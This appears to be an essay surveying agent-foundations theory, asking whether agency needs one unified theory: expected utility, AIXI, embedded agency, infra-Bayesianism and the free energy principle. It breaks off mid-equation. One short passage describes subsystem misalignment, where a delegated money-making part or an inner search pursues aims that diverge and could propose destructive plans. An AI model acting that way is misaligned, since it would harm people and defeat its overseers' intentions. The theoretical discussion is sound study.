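# Can There Be a Unified Theory of Agency, or Should Its Aspects Be Studied Separately?

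## What a theory of agency would have to cover

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can understand as pursuing goals using information about its surroundings. People are agents on almost any account, and many researchers also count animals, bacteria, companies, governments and some computer programs. Several disciplines study agents. Economists and decision theorists study choice, control engineers study how to steer processes that their instruments measure imperfectly, psychologists study perception and movement, biologists study how organisms keep themselves alive, and philosophers study what separates an action from something that merely happens to someone.

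Researchers disagree about whether all this is one subject. A unified theory of agency would be a single set of principles from which one could derive an account of every aspect of agency and of how the aspects fit together. Some researchers think they already have the outline of such a theory, and others think it has yet to be developed. Still others doubt that one can be found and would prefer good separate theories of planning, perception and other aspects of agency.

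### The aspects of agency

Making a cup of tea involves most of what a theory of agency has to explain. Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999), in *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, filmed three people making tea in a small university kitchen. Each wore a head-mounted camera that recorded where they were looking. All three had seen the kitchen before, but the kettle, the teapot and the other utensils had been moved, so they had to do some searching. Making the tea took about four minutes and involved 40 to 50 separate acts.

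A theory of agency would have to cover seven aspects: goals, perception, a world model, planning, action, a boundary and limited resources. Someone making tea shows all seven. Her goal is a cup of tea. She perceives the kitchen, and she has a world model, an internal representation of how her surroundings respond to what she does (a full kettle boils if she switches it on). She plans the order of the steps and then acts. A boundary separates her from the kitchen, and her time, memory and attention are limited.

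Goals are hard to observe. Land and colleagues describe tea-making as a hierarchy, in which "make the tea" breaks down into subgoals such as putting the kettle on, and those into acts such as filling the kettle. Filling the kettle breaks down again into nine simpler acts, from finding it to carrying it back to the worktop. This hierarchy makes sense of the filmed behavior, but nothing in the eye or hand movements marked where one of the larger units ended and the next began.

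Perceiving is partly something the tea-maker does, and where she looks depends on what she is trying to achieve. The eyes went to the next object an average of 0.56 seconds before the hands began to act on it, and moved on about 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished. During a task, fewer than 5 per cent of fixations, the pauses in which the eye takes in detail, were on anything irrelevant. Land and colleagues could assign roughly a third of the fixations on objects to a definite function: finding something for later use, directing the hand, guiding one object towards another (the lid to the kettle), or checking a quantity such as the water level. Finding something for later use only helps if she remembers where it is, so perception also depends on the world model.

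Planning and action are just as hard to separate. As one subject was putting the lid back on a full kettle, someone pointed out that he was making only one cup. Normally the body moved about half a second before the eyes, and the eyes about half a second before the hands. This time all three changed course within a tenth of a second of one another, and he began taking the lid off again.

A theory of agency would also have to cover limited resources. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* (Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues, 2025), 25 volunteers made tea and a jam sandwich while counting backwards from 357, in ones during one task and in threes during the other. Counting in threes slowed them down (tea took about 187 seconds on average, against 161 when counting in ones), and they looked at irrelevant objects more often. They also looked ahead of their hands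 by less, 0.08 seconds instead of 0.18, though that comparison rests on ten people per condition and two actions, pouring the water and adding the milk. Counting presumably interfered with these unrelated tasks because it drew on the same supply of attention, which suggests that limited resources are better treated as a constraint on every other item on the list than as a separate item.

A person's skin usually serves as their boundary, but the boundaries of other agents can be harder to draw. In their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues mention cell walls, skin and the encryption of internal emails as things that separate an agent from its environment. They also list ways in which a system can be more or less of an agent: how many options it has, how much its choices affect, how well it adapts when its circumstances change, how coherently it pursues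 a goal and whether it preserves itself. A system can have one of these properties without another. A satellite navigator, for example, is somewhat goal-directed but does nothing to preserve itself. MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether a few independent dimensions generate all the others, which is a smaller version of the question of whether there can be a unified theory of agency.

### Beliefs, desires and expected utility

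An older philosophical account, the standard theory of action, ties several of these aspects together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes it as the view that a movement is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. These states are the desires, beliefs and, in most recent versions, intentions that make sense of the action from the agent's own point of view. The tea-maker fills the kettle because she wants tea and believes that this is how to get it. The condition "in the right way" is meant to exclude accidents caused by such states. Suppose she wants to wake the household and believes that dropping the kettle would do it, and the thought so unnerves her that she drops it. Her desire and belief caused the crash, but she did not drop the kettle intentionally, and philosophers have found it difficult to say exactly what went wrong.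 The theory also looks too demanding for simple organisms, which may act without having beliefs or desires. Its defenders can reply that it covers intentional agency, which is one kind among several.

Decision theorists keep the beliefs and desires and put numbers on them. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the agent expects an outcome, and a utility measures how much she values it. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

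EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

Expected utility maximisation means choosing the option for which this sum is highest. Suppose the tea-maker likes milk and thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the milk in the fridge is still fresh. Tea with fresh milk has a utility of 10 for her, tea with sour milk 0 and black tea 6. Adding the milk has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than 6, so she adds it. If she had put the probability at 0.5, adding the milk would have had an expected utility of 5, and she would have drunk her tea black. Only her belief differs between the two cases. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding 100 to each does not change her choice.

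### Policies and decision processes

Most agents make a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation they face next. The usual mathematical tool for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states of the world (kettle empty, kettle full, kettle boiling), a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number that scores each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so a full kettle boils the same way no matter who filled it.

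A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. In a Markov decision process, the agent observes the current state directly, so its policy can ignore earlier observations. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. One can find it by working out the value of each state, which is the immediate reward from the best action there plus the average value of the states that may follow.

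The tea-maker can't directly observe whether the milk is fresh, though. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only clues to the state and acts on a probability for each possible state, which it revises as clues arrive. Suppose the tea-maker sniffs the milk, and her nose is right nine times in ten, whether the milk is fresh or sour. If it smells fine, the probability that it is fresh rises from 0.7 to about 0.95, and she adds it. If it smells off, the probability drops to about 0.21, and she drinks her tea black. Sniffing first has an expected utility of 8.34, against 7 for pouring without sniffing, so it is worth doing if the effort lowers her utility by less than 1.34. The value of perception depends on the agent's goal. If she liked black tea as much as tea with fresh milk, sniffing would be worth nothing.

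This framework already unifies much of agency. It represents goals as rewards, perception as the arrival of clues, the world model as the table of probabilities, and planning and action as finding a policy and carrying it out. But it takes for granted the boundary between agent and environment, and it ignores the resources that computation uses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, likens the usual set-up to a video game. The player sits outside the game, sees only the screen and touches only the controller. A person making tea, by contrast, is inside the kitchen she acts on, and her head is too small to hold a detailed model of everything around it.

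### What "unified" can mean

People who argue about a unified theory of agency do not always want the same thing. Some want one definition that separates agents from everything else. Others want one formalism that covers every aspect of agency, such as a decision process extended to include boundaries and limited resources. A more modest aim is to find a few principles that connect separate models, so that a result about one kind of agent, or one aspect of agency, carries over to another.

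A theory can provide one of these without the others. A definition can be useful without explaining how perception works. A formalism need not settle what counts as an agent, since one can write down a Markov decision process for a stone whose only action is falling. Researchers can also use connecting principles without agreeing on a formalism. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* argues for this last kind of unity. It objects to reduction because explaining markets as nothing but individual decisions loses the properties that make markets interesting. It favors looking for structure that two fields share, as the Langlands program in mathematics looks for correspondences between number theory and geometry without turning either into the other. The essay proposes something similar for agent foundations, biology, governance and research on cooperation, while noting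 that it may not work.

### What the theory is for

A theory of agency could describe the agents that exist, set a standard of rationality for them to meet, or guide people who want to build new ones. A theory that does one of these well may not do another well.

Expected utility maximisation is a reasonable standard for choosing, since it is hard to fault the tea-maker's calculation if her numbers are right. It works less well as a description of how people choose. The volunteers behaved differently when they counted backwards in threes, even though counting changes neither the chance that the milk is fresh nor how much anyone likes milk, and so leaves the calculation the same. One can add a penalty for thinking, but the theory assumes an ideal agent with unlimited time and memory, so it provides no way to work out how large the penalty should be. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural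 kind* makes a similar distinction, arguing that the consistency conditions from which theorists derive expected utility have more to do with rationality than with agency.

The gap between a standard and a design can be even wider. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate, given certain assumptions, but no computer could run AIXI itself. *Embedded Agency* describes the agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. *Ideal agent* suggests that there may not be a best approximation to build either. For any agent one could build, it might be possible to build another slightly closer to the ideal, just as there is no largest rational number below pi.

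Description can also succeed alone. The timings of Land and colleagues are good evidence about how people make tea, but nobody could tell from them whether the eyes should lead by half a second, or how to build a robot with the same habit. Construction can also come before explanation. *Embedded Agency* describes current optimisation methods as finding things nobody understands and seeing whether they achieve the goal.

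Some disagreements about theories of agency are about what the theory is meant to explain. David Velleman objected that the standard theory of action misses human action at its best, because a person can disown the desire that moves her to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replied that the theory is meant to explain intentional action, and that explaining self-control and wholeheartedness is a further task.

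### Where the dispute arose

Much of the recent argument comes from agent foundations, a research programme that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Agent Foundations*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, describes the subject as minds that try to make what they want happen. Some researchers in the field think that AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, depends on understanding such minds in general. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explains that the field studies a real phenomenon by almost purely mathematical means, and that experiments help little because the agents of interest are far more powerful than any that existed at the time of writing. General principles appeal to these researchers because a model of one aspect of one existing system might not apply to such agents.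 One commenter objected that humans and present-day AI models are available for study, and that a theory of agency should explain in which ways they resemble agents and in which ways they don't.

Researchers both divide agency into separate problems and treat it as one subject. *Embedded Agency*, for example, divides its subject into four problems (choice, world models, trust in more capable successors, and conflict between an agent's parts) but presents them all as subproblems of a single concept. Researchers can agree that the existing theory has serious gaps, as the slogan "we are confused about agency" implies, and still disagree about whether filling them requires one better theory or several.

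Researchers in cognitive science and biology have also faced the question of whether to seek a unified theory. Allen Newell argued against building a separate model for every cognitive experiment and published *Unified Theories of Cognition* in 1990, but many of his colleagues kept building separate models. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth (2026) observes that living things share some deep principles, such as Darwinian evolution and thermodynamic limits, but also rely on many distinct mechanisms. Wyeth expects agency to be similar, more intricate than confusing. A reader replied that biologists in 1900 were still confused about fundamental things, such as the networks through which genes regulate one another.

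## One theory from ideal rationality

The best reason to think a unified theory of agency already exists comes from the study of ideal agents. If every coherent agent chooses in the same way, whatever it wants and whatever it is made of, then one theory of choice covers them all. AIXI adds an account of how such an agent could learn about a world it initially knows nothing about, which extends the theory to perception, world models and planning.

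### Why coherent choice might have only one form

Someone could choose by maximising expected utility, by picking the option with the best worst case, or by picking the one most likely to turn out tolerably. Decision theorists usually defend expected utility maximisation with a representation theorem, a proof that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls these theorems the most compelling arguments for the rule.

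The theorems start from preferences and derive the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, one can offer her a choice between Bangkok and a lottery for the other two cities, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when the lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

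John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such numbers exist for all her lotteries if her preferences meet four conditions, which *Money-Pump Arguments* lists as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness means she can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Independence means that if she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a half chance of tea to a half chance of coffee when the other half of each lottery is the same. Continuity means that if she prefers C to B and B to A, she likes some lottery between A and C exactly as much as she likes B.

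A lottery's probabilities are given, but the probability that the milk is fresh is not, so Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities. The agent ranks acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If her ranking meets Savage's conditions, it determines a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. Roughly, if the tea-maker would rather bet on the milk being fresh than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, she treats fresh milk as more probable than heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that these numbers need not be her actual beliefs and desires.

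Neither theorem restricts what the agent wants or how it works inside. If a person, a company and a chess program all met the conditions, their choices would have the same form, and they would differ only in their probabilities and utilities. Researchers in agent foundations are looking for this kind of generality.

The usual argument for the conditions is that an agent that doesn't meet them would throw away things it values. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee and tea to cocoa. She has a cup of tea, and pays a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for cocoa and a third to swap the cocoa for tea. She now has tea again, but is three pennies poorer. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness, transitivity and independence with arguments of this kind, though some philosophers still reject independence.

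The essay *there are no coherence theorems* objects that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent meets their conditions. The separate claim that sufficiently advanced agents will meet those conditions rests on assumptions about how agents behave when offered trades.

An agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid needless losses. Suppose it prefers tea with a biscuit to tea alone, but can't rank coffee against either. It might swap the tea and biscuit for coffee, then swap the coffee for tea alone, and so lose the biscuit for nothing. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. Its preferences would still have a gap, so no single utility function would represent them. Many philosophers also doubt that rationality requires completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia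 of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and ask only that the agent could fill its gaps without breaking the other conditions. The theorems therefore make a strong case that the choices of agents with complete preferences share one form, but a weaker case that every capable agent will have complete preferences.

### From choosing to learning

Savage's conditions also put few limits on what an agent believes. They allow the tea-maker to be almost certain that the milk will turn into wine, as long as she bets accordingly. AIXI fills this gap by specifying the agent's initial beliefs and how it revises them.

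In each cycle of the model in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of m cycles. If it knew exactly how the environment worked, it could go through every possible sequence of actions and pick the best, which Hutter regards as unremarkable. The difficulty is choosing well in an environment it doesn't know.

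AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. Together they cover every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI gives a program of length ℓ bits an initial weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and every extra bit halves the weight. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, and it formalizes the old advice to prefer simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones.

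AIXI learns by discarding programs that would have produced something other than what it has seen, while keeping the relative weights of the rest unchanged. Chance needs no special treatment, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic programs.

To plan, AIXI looks ahead to the end of its life and works backwards. At each of its own turns it assumes that it will take the best action, and at each of the environment's turns it averages over what might happen, using the weights of the surviving programs. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

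aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

Each max and Σ ranges over what is in the brackets directly after it. The current cycle is k and the last is m, and aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k. U is a universal computer (not utility), which can run any program, and q is a program of length ℓ(q). The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given these actions, would produce exactly these observations and rewards. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. The alternating max and Σ represent the agent's choices and the environment's responses in the order they would happen, and "arg max" gives the action with the highest value.

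A small case shows how the parts work together. Suppose AIXI faces a machine with two buttons, and only two programs could be running it:

| Program | Length | Weight | Steady button pays | Risky button pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 5 | 0 |
| q₂ | 4 bits | 1/16 | 5 | 12 |

The shorter program has twice the weight, so AIXI in effect gives it a probability of 2/3. With one press left, the steady button scores 5 × (1/8 + 1/16) = 15/16 and the risky button scores 12 × 1/16 = 12/16. AIXI therefore presses the steady button.

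With two presses left, AIXI presses the risky button first. Pressing the steady button first would teach it nothing, so it would do best to press the same button again, for a total reward of 10 and a score of 10 × 3/16 = 30/16. If it presses the risky button first and q₁ is running the machine, it gets nothing, discards q₂ and gets 5 from the steady button, which contributes 5 × 1/8 = 10/16. If q₂ is running the machine, AIXI gets 12, discards q₁ and presses the risky button again, which contributes 24 × 1/16 = 24/16. The total score for trying the risky button first is therefore 34/16, higher than the 30/16 for the steady button. Dividing these scores by the total weight, 3/16, gives expected rewards of about 11.3 and 10. AIXI has no separate rule for when to explore; it tries the risky button because it can use what it learns on the next press.

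### How much AIXI covers

The formula covers the same aspects of agency as a partially observable Markov decision process: goals, perception, a world model, planning and action. But AIXI learns its world model instead of being given one. Hutter compares the theory to string theory as a candidate for a grand unification, and suggests that researchers could treat existing AI methods as approximations to it. He also argues that other abilities should emerge without anyone building them in. For example, AIXI should learn to reason logically if that helps it collect reward.

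Hutter acknowledges that most of his claims about the facets of intelligence, including those about logic and creativity, have not been proved. We do know that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. That is a weak guarantee, since an agent can meet it by doing very well in a few environments and badly in most. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that AIXI also has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. But AIXI comes top by definition, because the measure uses the same weights as AIXI's prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI can score close to the minimum with a different choice of universal computer.

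An approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI-CTW learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It was impressive in 2011 for one agent to learn all three. But MC-AIXI-CTW replaced the space of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors, so its success is only modest practical evidence for the ideal.

AIXI leaves out three things that a theory of agency would need. The most obvious is a limit on computation. Even Hutter's time-limited version, AIXItl, needs time proportional to t × 2^l in each cycle to match every agent with a program of at most l bits and a time limit of t. For a program of 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30.

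AIXI also has no model of itself. Its hypotheses describe the environment, with AIXI's actions as inputs. Hutter leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware even in the technical sense of using a model of its own algorithm.

Hutter's set-up also assumes a boundary between agent and environment from the start. The two are machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes but do their own computations on "mutually inaccessible" ones, so nothing in the environment can read or alter AIXI's computations. A real robot, by contrast, could spill the kettle over its own circuits, and it ought to be able to think about what would happen if it did.

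### Agents inside their worlds

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant take up these omissions. They contrast Alexei, the video-game player who represents the usual theory, with Emmy, who lives in the world she acts on. They list four ways she differs from him. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. They divide the resulting difficulties into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

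Decision theory, in this division, is about how to compare actions when one's own choice is a fact about the world like any other. Suppose an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own source code and decides by searching for proofs about what would follow from each action. If it found a proof of the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing," it would take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, whenever one can prove this about a sentence, one can prove the sentence. So an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

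An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 in this simple case, but it can fail in the same way when its world is harder to predict. Making the agent uncertain about its own hardware often doesn't help. A better fix is to have it try each action occasionally, which works if it faces similar choices often enough to learn from them.

The problem with embedded world-models is that an agent too small to hold a full description of its world may not have the truth among its hypotheses. Suppose the two-button machine's risky button pays nothing on the first press, while the machine warms up, and 12 on every press after that. Neither program on the agent's list describes this, so after pressing the risky button once, the agent discards q₂ for good and presses the other button for 5 each time for the rest of its life. AIXI's list would include the right program, but Emmy's might not.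 She also hasn't worked out all the consequences of what she already knows, a problem that researchers have tried to solve with logical induction.

Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or turns itself into one. The agent can't check the successor by predicting everything it will do, because if it could, it would have little need of a successor. The agent might instead demand a proof that the successor's reasoning is reliable. Löb's theorem is again an obstacle, because a consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. An agent that insisted on such a proof would have to reject even a successor that reasoned exactly as it did.

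Subsystem alignment is about conflict within an agent. Someone who wants to save the world may need money, and may leave that task to a part of herself, or to a program, whose only goal is to make money. That part or program could then propose plans that look like good ways to make money but would destroy the world. Such a conflict can also arise by accident, when an agent searches a large space of possible solutions and the best one it finds is itself something that searches for solutions, with slightly different aims.

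Demski and Garrabrant say these are "not four separate problems". They also describe Emmy's four differences from Alexei as entangled. For example, she can improve herself because she consists of parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which blurs the line between her outputs and everyone else's.

Löb's theorem gives some support to the view in *Embedded Agency*, since it causes trouble in both decision theory and delegation. But problems with a common source can still have separate solutions. Fire, flooding and subsidence all threaten a house because it stands in the physical world, but they need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to study the problems together but doesn't show that one theory will solve them.

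### Putting AIXI inside its world

Several researchers have tried to repair AIXI instead of replacing it. The most direct repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations, as one stream that a single program might be producing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI and show that it can fail in an easy environment that copies each action back as the next reward. Ordinary AIXI would learn this pattern, but there is a sequence of actions after which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match its latest action.

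The trouble arises because AIXI is harder to compute than any of the programs it considers, so none of its hypotheses can describe how it chooses its actions. Joint AIXI still treats those actions as evidence about which hypothesis is right. But Wyeth and Hutter had to assume that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. They also found that rescaling its probabilities to always sum to one lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, even against the adversary. Whether something similar works for environments that involve chance is an open question.

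Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It gives both the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases. With the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, and it can appear in its own hypotheses. A computer can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle, though nobody could tell when they had settled. The agent still has unlimited computing time, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

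At the other extreme, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just a set of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world, which removes the boundary between agent and world entirely. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their criticism points to a difficulty for a unified theory of embedded agents, which would have to remove the boundary that many of AIXI's theorems depend on.

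*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) keeps the boundary between an agent's actions and its perceptions, but drops the assumption that the two have separate explanations. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. If the agent gives any weight to the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge on the correct ones.

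A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when there are several agents. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might be following. The first agent's best policy, given its list, may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, which may change that agent's best policy to one missing from the first agent's list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress by proving that there is a predictor that can consistently reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

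Agents of this kind can also behave differently from ordinary ones. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate, without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will refuse to cooperate, because refusing earns it more whatever the other does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. This evidential reasoning follows naturally from the shared explanation, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent gives it more weight from the start.

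The work brings perception, learning, self-prediction and cooperation into one formalism, which supports the case for a unified theory. It also assumes that an agent should consider more than what its choice causes, and many decision theorists disagree. The agent weighs every computable universe, so the theory does not explain how an agent much smaller than its world should think.

### Replacing one prior with many

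The learning-theoretic programme of Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, takes a different approach to the whole problem. It aims for a theory of agents built on guarantees about learning. Given a class of possible worlds, an agent should do almost as well as if it had known from the start which one it was in. The amount by which it falls short is called its regret. Such guarantees normally require the true world to be in the class, and an agent like Emmy cannot count on that.

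Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, tries to get around this by letting each hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The idea has roots in Isaac Levi and Peter Walley's work on imprecise probability. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses their standard tool, the credal set, a set of distributions that includes its limits and every mixture of its members. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "The kettle boils within five minutes" corresponds to the set of all distributions under which it does, whatever they imply about the weather. The hypothesis can be true even if nobody could describe the world completely.

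An agent with such beliefs can't compute a single expected utility for each option, so it compares the lowest expected utility each could have. Suppose the steady button yields 5 and the risky one yields 12 with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. An agent that settled on 0.45 would expect 5.4 from the risky button and press it. An infra-Bayesian agent would press the steady one, because the risky button's expected value could be as low as 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. Such an agent doesn't have the single probability function that Savage's conditions require, so the programme also challenges the claim that coherent choice has only one form.

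An agent that reasons from the worst case may abandon a plan it had good reason to make, because the worst case after seeing a piece of evidence may differ from the worst case beforehand. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that infra-Bayesianism therefore goes beyond ordinary credal sets, using basic elements that combine probabilities with an extra number, the offset. The offset records the value at stake in situations that the agent now knows it isn't in, so that its later choices still fit its original plan.

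Much of the detailed mathematics concerns bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* seeks algorithms whose expected regret stays below a known limit, whichever hypothesis in a class is true. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that this standard is easier to meet than some others, because it compares the agent's reward with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. If the risky button in fact pays out 60 per cent of the time, it yields an average of 7.2 a press, but an agent that earns 5 a press from the steady button still has no regret. The guarantee is therefore less useful when conditions are better than the worst case.

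Bandits also leave out most of what makes agency complicated. Pulling one lever doesn't change what the others will do later, so the agent has to learn but hardly has to plan. Kosoy's proposals go much further. In 2021 she published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an agent could locate itself in the physical world by asking which computations that world is running. A complete theory would have to combine partial beliefs of this kind with planning over many steps and limited computing time, and bandit results are still a long way from that.

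## One theory from self-maintenance

AIXI starts with an agent that already has inputs, outputs and a reward, while the British neuroscientist Karl Friston starts with something simpler, a thing that continues to exist. A bacterium and a person both maintain their shape and chemistry while heat, friction and chance tend to break them down. According to Friston's free energy principle, anything that persists in this way behaves as if it had beliefs about its surroundings and acted on them. If so, one could derive perception, action, goals and even the agent's boundary from its survival alone.

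Active inference is a method for modelling agents that grew out of the principle. The modeller writes down what an agent expects and prefers, then works out what it would do. Supporters often present the method and the principle together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The method could produce good models of people and robots even if the principle were false, and it could be useless even if the principle were true.

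### Persistence and surprise

The tea-maker's body temperature stays close to 37°C, although her atoms could just as well be at 10°C or 60°C. An observer who recorded her for long enough could work out how probable each state is for her. The surprise of a state or an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p, and is unrelated to the feeling of surprise. Something certain has a surprise of 0, while a probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A body temperature of 25°C has a high surprise for a person but a low one for a lizard.

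On Friston's view, persisting means repeatedly returning to a small set of possible states, and so keeping average surprise low. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) put this informally in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*: "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". The evidence consists of observations that are probable for that kind of thing.

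Surprise is hard to calculate because it depends on every hidden circumstance that could have produced an observation. A hundred yes-or-no facts about the kitchen would give about 10^30 combinations to add up. Variational free energy is a substitute that needs only a model and a current belief.

### How perception and action lower free energy

Let s be a hidden state of the world and o an observation. The agent's model gives p(s, o), the probability of the two together, and q(s) is the probability the agent currently gives to each hidden state. Free energy is

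F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s, o)]

Since p(s, o) = p(s | o) × p(o), this splits into two parts:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first part is a divergence, Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)]. It measures how far the agent's belief is from the one that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, would give after observing o. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The second part is the surprise, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and equals it when the agent's belief matches the one from Bayes' rule.

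Suppose the tea-maker again gives a probability of 0.7 to the milk being fresh, and sniffs it with a nose that is right nine times in ten. It smells off. The probability of that smell was 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, so its surprise is −ln 0.34, or about 1.08. The free energy depends on what she now believes:

| Probability she gives to fresh milk | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
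| 0.70 (her old belief) | 0.56 | 1.08 | 1.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| 0.21 (the correct belief) | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.18 |

On this account, perception is the change of belief that lowers free energy from 1.64 to 1.08. Free energy would rise again if she became almost sure that the milk was sour. No belief can bring it below 1.08, because the milk still smells off.

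Action can lower surprise. Suppose she throws the milk away and opens another carton, with the same expectations, and this one smells fine. The surprise of that smell is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42, and free energy falls to 0.42 once she has updated her belief. She has changed what she observes to fit what she expected. The theory appeals to people who want a unified one in large part because perception and action both lower free energy.

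An old objection is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would sit in a dark, silent room. Friston answers that surprise depends on what kind of thing the agent is. People seldom spend long in dark rooms, and anyone who stayed in one would soon be starving, which is a very improbable state for a living person. This answer counts an agent's goals among its expectations, so the tea-maker makes tea because she expects, in the theory's sense of the word, to be drinking it.

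### From a boundary to beliefs

The argument so far assumes that the system has a model and beliefs. The free energy principle is also supposed to explain why a physical system would seem to have them at all. Friston and colleagues start by defining a thing as whatever has a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside doesn't influence directly, and active states, which the outside doesn't influence directly. In a bacterium, the cell membrane could supply the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it the active ones.

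They also assume that the thing has reached a nonequilibrium steady state, a lasting pattern that a flow of energy sustains, as a flow of wax vapour sustains a candle flame. Apart from random fluctuations, such a system moves according to

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x)

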